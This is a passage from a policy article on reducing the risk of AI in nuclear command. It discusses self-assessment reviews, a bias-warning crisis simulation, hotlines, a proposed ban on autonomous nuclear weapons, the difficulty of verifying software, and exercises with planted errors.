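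Reviewers could, for example, trace one alarm from the satellite to the president and ask at each step what the software had removed, who could see the original data and what would happen if the software failed. This would address the problem of human control over warning and advice, and would also reveal arrangements that no pledge mentions, such as a conventional intelligence tool that feeds a nuclear briefing.

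The great advantage of these reviews is that a state benefits from finding its own faults even if its rival does nothing. In February 2026 five organisations supported the reviews in a joint statement, the European Leadership Network's *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (2026). One of the five was the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. Its support suggests that the idea has some appeal in China, though a think tank cannot commit the Chinese government.

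A rival would learn little from such a review. If Washington announced that its experts had found no serious problem, Moscow would have no way to verify this, and publishing the faults would help an attacker. The two governments could still exchange their methods, such as the questions their reviewers asked. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could develop a common framework for assessing AI risks. They compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

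### Warning people about their own bias

The European Leadership Network has developed a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework to help governments find such risks. It covers six technologies together: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technology. A cyberattack might cut off one source of information just as a deepfake appears in another, and a review of either technology alone could miss the combined effect.

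Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop that tried out warnings based on the framework. Groups of analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times:

1. In the first round they had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options.
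2. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
3. In the third, those problems remained, but the software also flagged points at which bias might enter, before the group discussed its decision. It did not recommend a choice.

Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it did not. Leaders may therefore ignore software just when it could correct their mistakes, and they could ignore a warning about bias for the same reason.

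The simulation's design cannot show how well the warnings worked. Every group saw them last, after playing the same crisis twice, so any improvement might have come from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of the warnings from that of practice by giving some groups a third round without warnings. They describe the simulation as a prototype and wanted to provoke reflection more than to measure performance. The framework is also a self-assessment, so it depends on a government's willingness to criticise itself, and other states would see the results only if that government published them.

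### Hotlines, conduct and a narrow ban

Some measures avoid the problem of secret software because they rely on actions each side can see the other take. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents that involve AI, which they think could be especially relevant for India and Pakistan. If a software fault sent an Indian drone across the border, an Indian officer could call Pakistan and explain. Pakistan might not believe the explanation, but it could compare it with what the drone did next.

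They also look back to two US-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities, which regulated behaviour instead of limiting weapons. China, France, Russia and the United States have since joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, and Su and colleagues would build on it for autonomous vessels. If a drone keeps its distance from a submarine, the submarine's crew does not need to know what software the drone runs. But these rules would not address errors inside a warning centre.

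For the near term, Su and colleagues favour an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Since no such system is thought to be in operation, states would have little to give up, though Russia's alleged development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, could be an obstacle. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its drones conventional and fit them with nuclear weapons later. States would find this broader ban harder to evade, but also harder to agree on.

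Choosing a forum is also difficult. The NPT does not include India, Israel and Pakistan, and the talks on autonomous weapons must stay within the scope of the conventional weapons treaty. Su and colleagues consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic. They see more promise in bilateral and multilateral talks on risk reduction, and would use the REAIM summits and an existing initiative on the conditions for disarmament to develop ideas.

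### Why software is hard to inspect

Kimball also proposes that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. He says the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 and China has about 550, and argues that states could check such a freeze from a distance with their own intelligence. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take time to build.

Software has no such outward signs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that states can reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear stockpiles, but that AI is a general-purpose technology already used in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

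If Russia let American inspectors into a missile-warning centre, they could count the officers and watch one press an "approve" button, but they could not tell which signals the software had discarded before anyone saw them. They would need the program and its settings to find out. Russia would have good reason to refuse to share them, because they could also show the United States how to hide a real attack or fake one.

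Even with full access to every number in a neural network, inspectors would still struggle to predict how it would respond to unfamiliar data. After they left, Russia could install a new version in minutes.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A computer can calculate a short code from a file, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Russia could give the Americans the hash of the version it had tested, and they could later compare it with the hash of the installed version without reading the program. But they would have to trust the computer that calculated the hash, and every legitimate security update would change it. A match also would not show whether another program had filtered the data first.

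That last gap may be large. Shanahan expects some of the most serious risks to come from conventional intelligence and decision-support systems that shape what nuclear commanders believe. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 began with an ordinary chatbot, well outside nuclear command. A state could truthfully declare that its nuclear command used no AI and still base a nuclear decision on such a report.

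Without reliable verification, governments have little reason to accept limits that would disadvantage an honest state, such as a ban on faster warning software. They have more reason to adopt safeguards they would want regardless of what their rivals did.

### What a state could show instead

A government could publish its procedures without publishing its source code. It could say who must approve an alarm, whether that person sees the original sensor data, and whether crews still have to carry out the launch order. The United States already discloses that the defence secretary must approve nuclear plans, and India has publicly described its command structure. A written procedure gives a foreign government something definite to ask about, although it does not prove that officers follow it.

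Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. In his September editorial, he also proposes independent audits. The group would have to rely mostly on what states told it, but repeated reports would still help because members could ask why an answer had changed since the year before.

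Exercises could provide better evidence, since they show people at work. Two states could write a set of fictional crises together, run them separately with their own officers and compare the results. Because the data would be invented, neither state would have to reveal what its real satellites can detect.

The organisers could plant errors in the software's advice and count how many the officers caught. Suppose they planted 20 errors and set a pass mark of 15. If the errors were independent, officers who normally catch 90 per cent of them would pass about 99 times in 100, and officers who catch only half would pass about twice in 100. A fairly short exercise could therefore distinguish careful checking from poor, whereas testing a system for very rare failures takes thousands of cases.

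The exercise would measure how the crew performed that day. Officers who know that somebody has planted errors will look for them, and a government could send its best crew or rehearse the answers. Choosing the crew at random and letting foreign observers watch would reduce both problems, if the military agreed. In a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no current simulation can fully reproduce nuclear command in a real crisis.

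Doctrine can also be evidence, particularly when the forces match it. If a country says it will not launch on warning and has submarines that can retaliate later, its rivals have some reason to believe its leaders would take time to check an alarm. Moving away from prompt retaliation, as Kimball recommends, would make errors in warning software less dangerous even if nobody inspected the software. Rivals would still worry that the country might secretly change its procedures in a crisis.

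### Whether vague wording helps

Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, although they have not formally committed to renouncing one. It thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. It also notes that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new. General wording lets them do that and still sign something, much as Jake Sullivan argued when he defended the agreement between Biden and Xi.

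Critics such as Saltini and Pan think pledges without benchmarks and rules create only an "illusion of safety." According to an article in War on the Rocks, preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

The scope of a promise may matter more to nuclear-armed states than its precision. None of them voted for the UN resolution, even though its phrase "human control and oversight" is imprecise. Biden and Xi did agree on a sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Precision can still make agreement harder. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states reached consensus in September 2026 only after dropping words such as "predictable" and "explainable".

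Perry World House thinks there is time to fill in the details, because armed forces absorb AI slowly and an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. Shanahan, however, calls the pace of change "relentless" and says that developments in the year since his article have made the risks worse. They may be looking at different parts of the military. Nuclear command tends to change slowly, while the conventional systems that supply it with information can change much faster.

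A general promise does most harm when officials treat it as proof that the problem is solved. It does less harm if the same document sets a date for the next step, such as exchanging lists of the actions each side considers critical. Shanahan hoped that the next meeting between Trump and Xi would start to turn the principle into concrete measures. The two countries could begin with a single rule, such as requiring that data from a second sensor reach the people who judge an alarm without passing through the software that raised it. Neither country could fully check the other's compliance, but both could write the rule into their procedures and test their officers on it.
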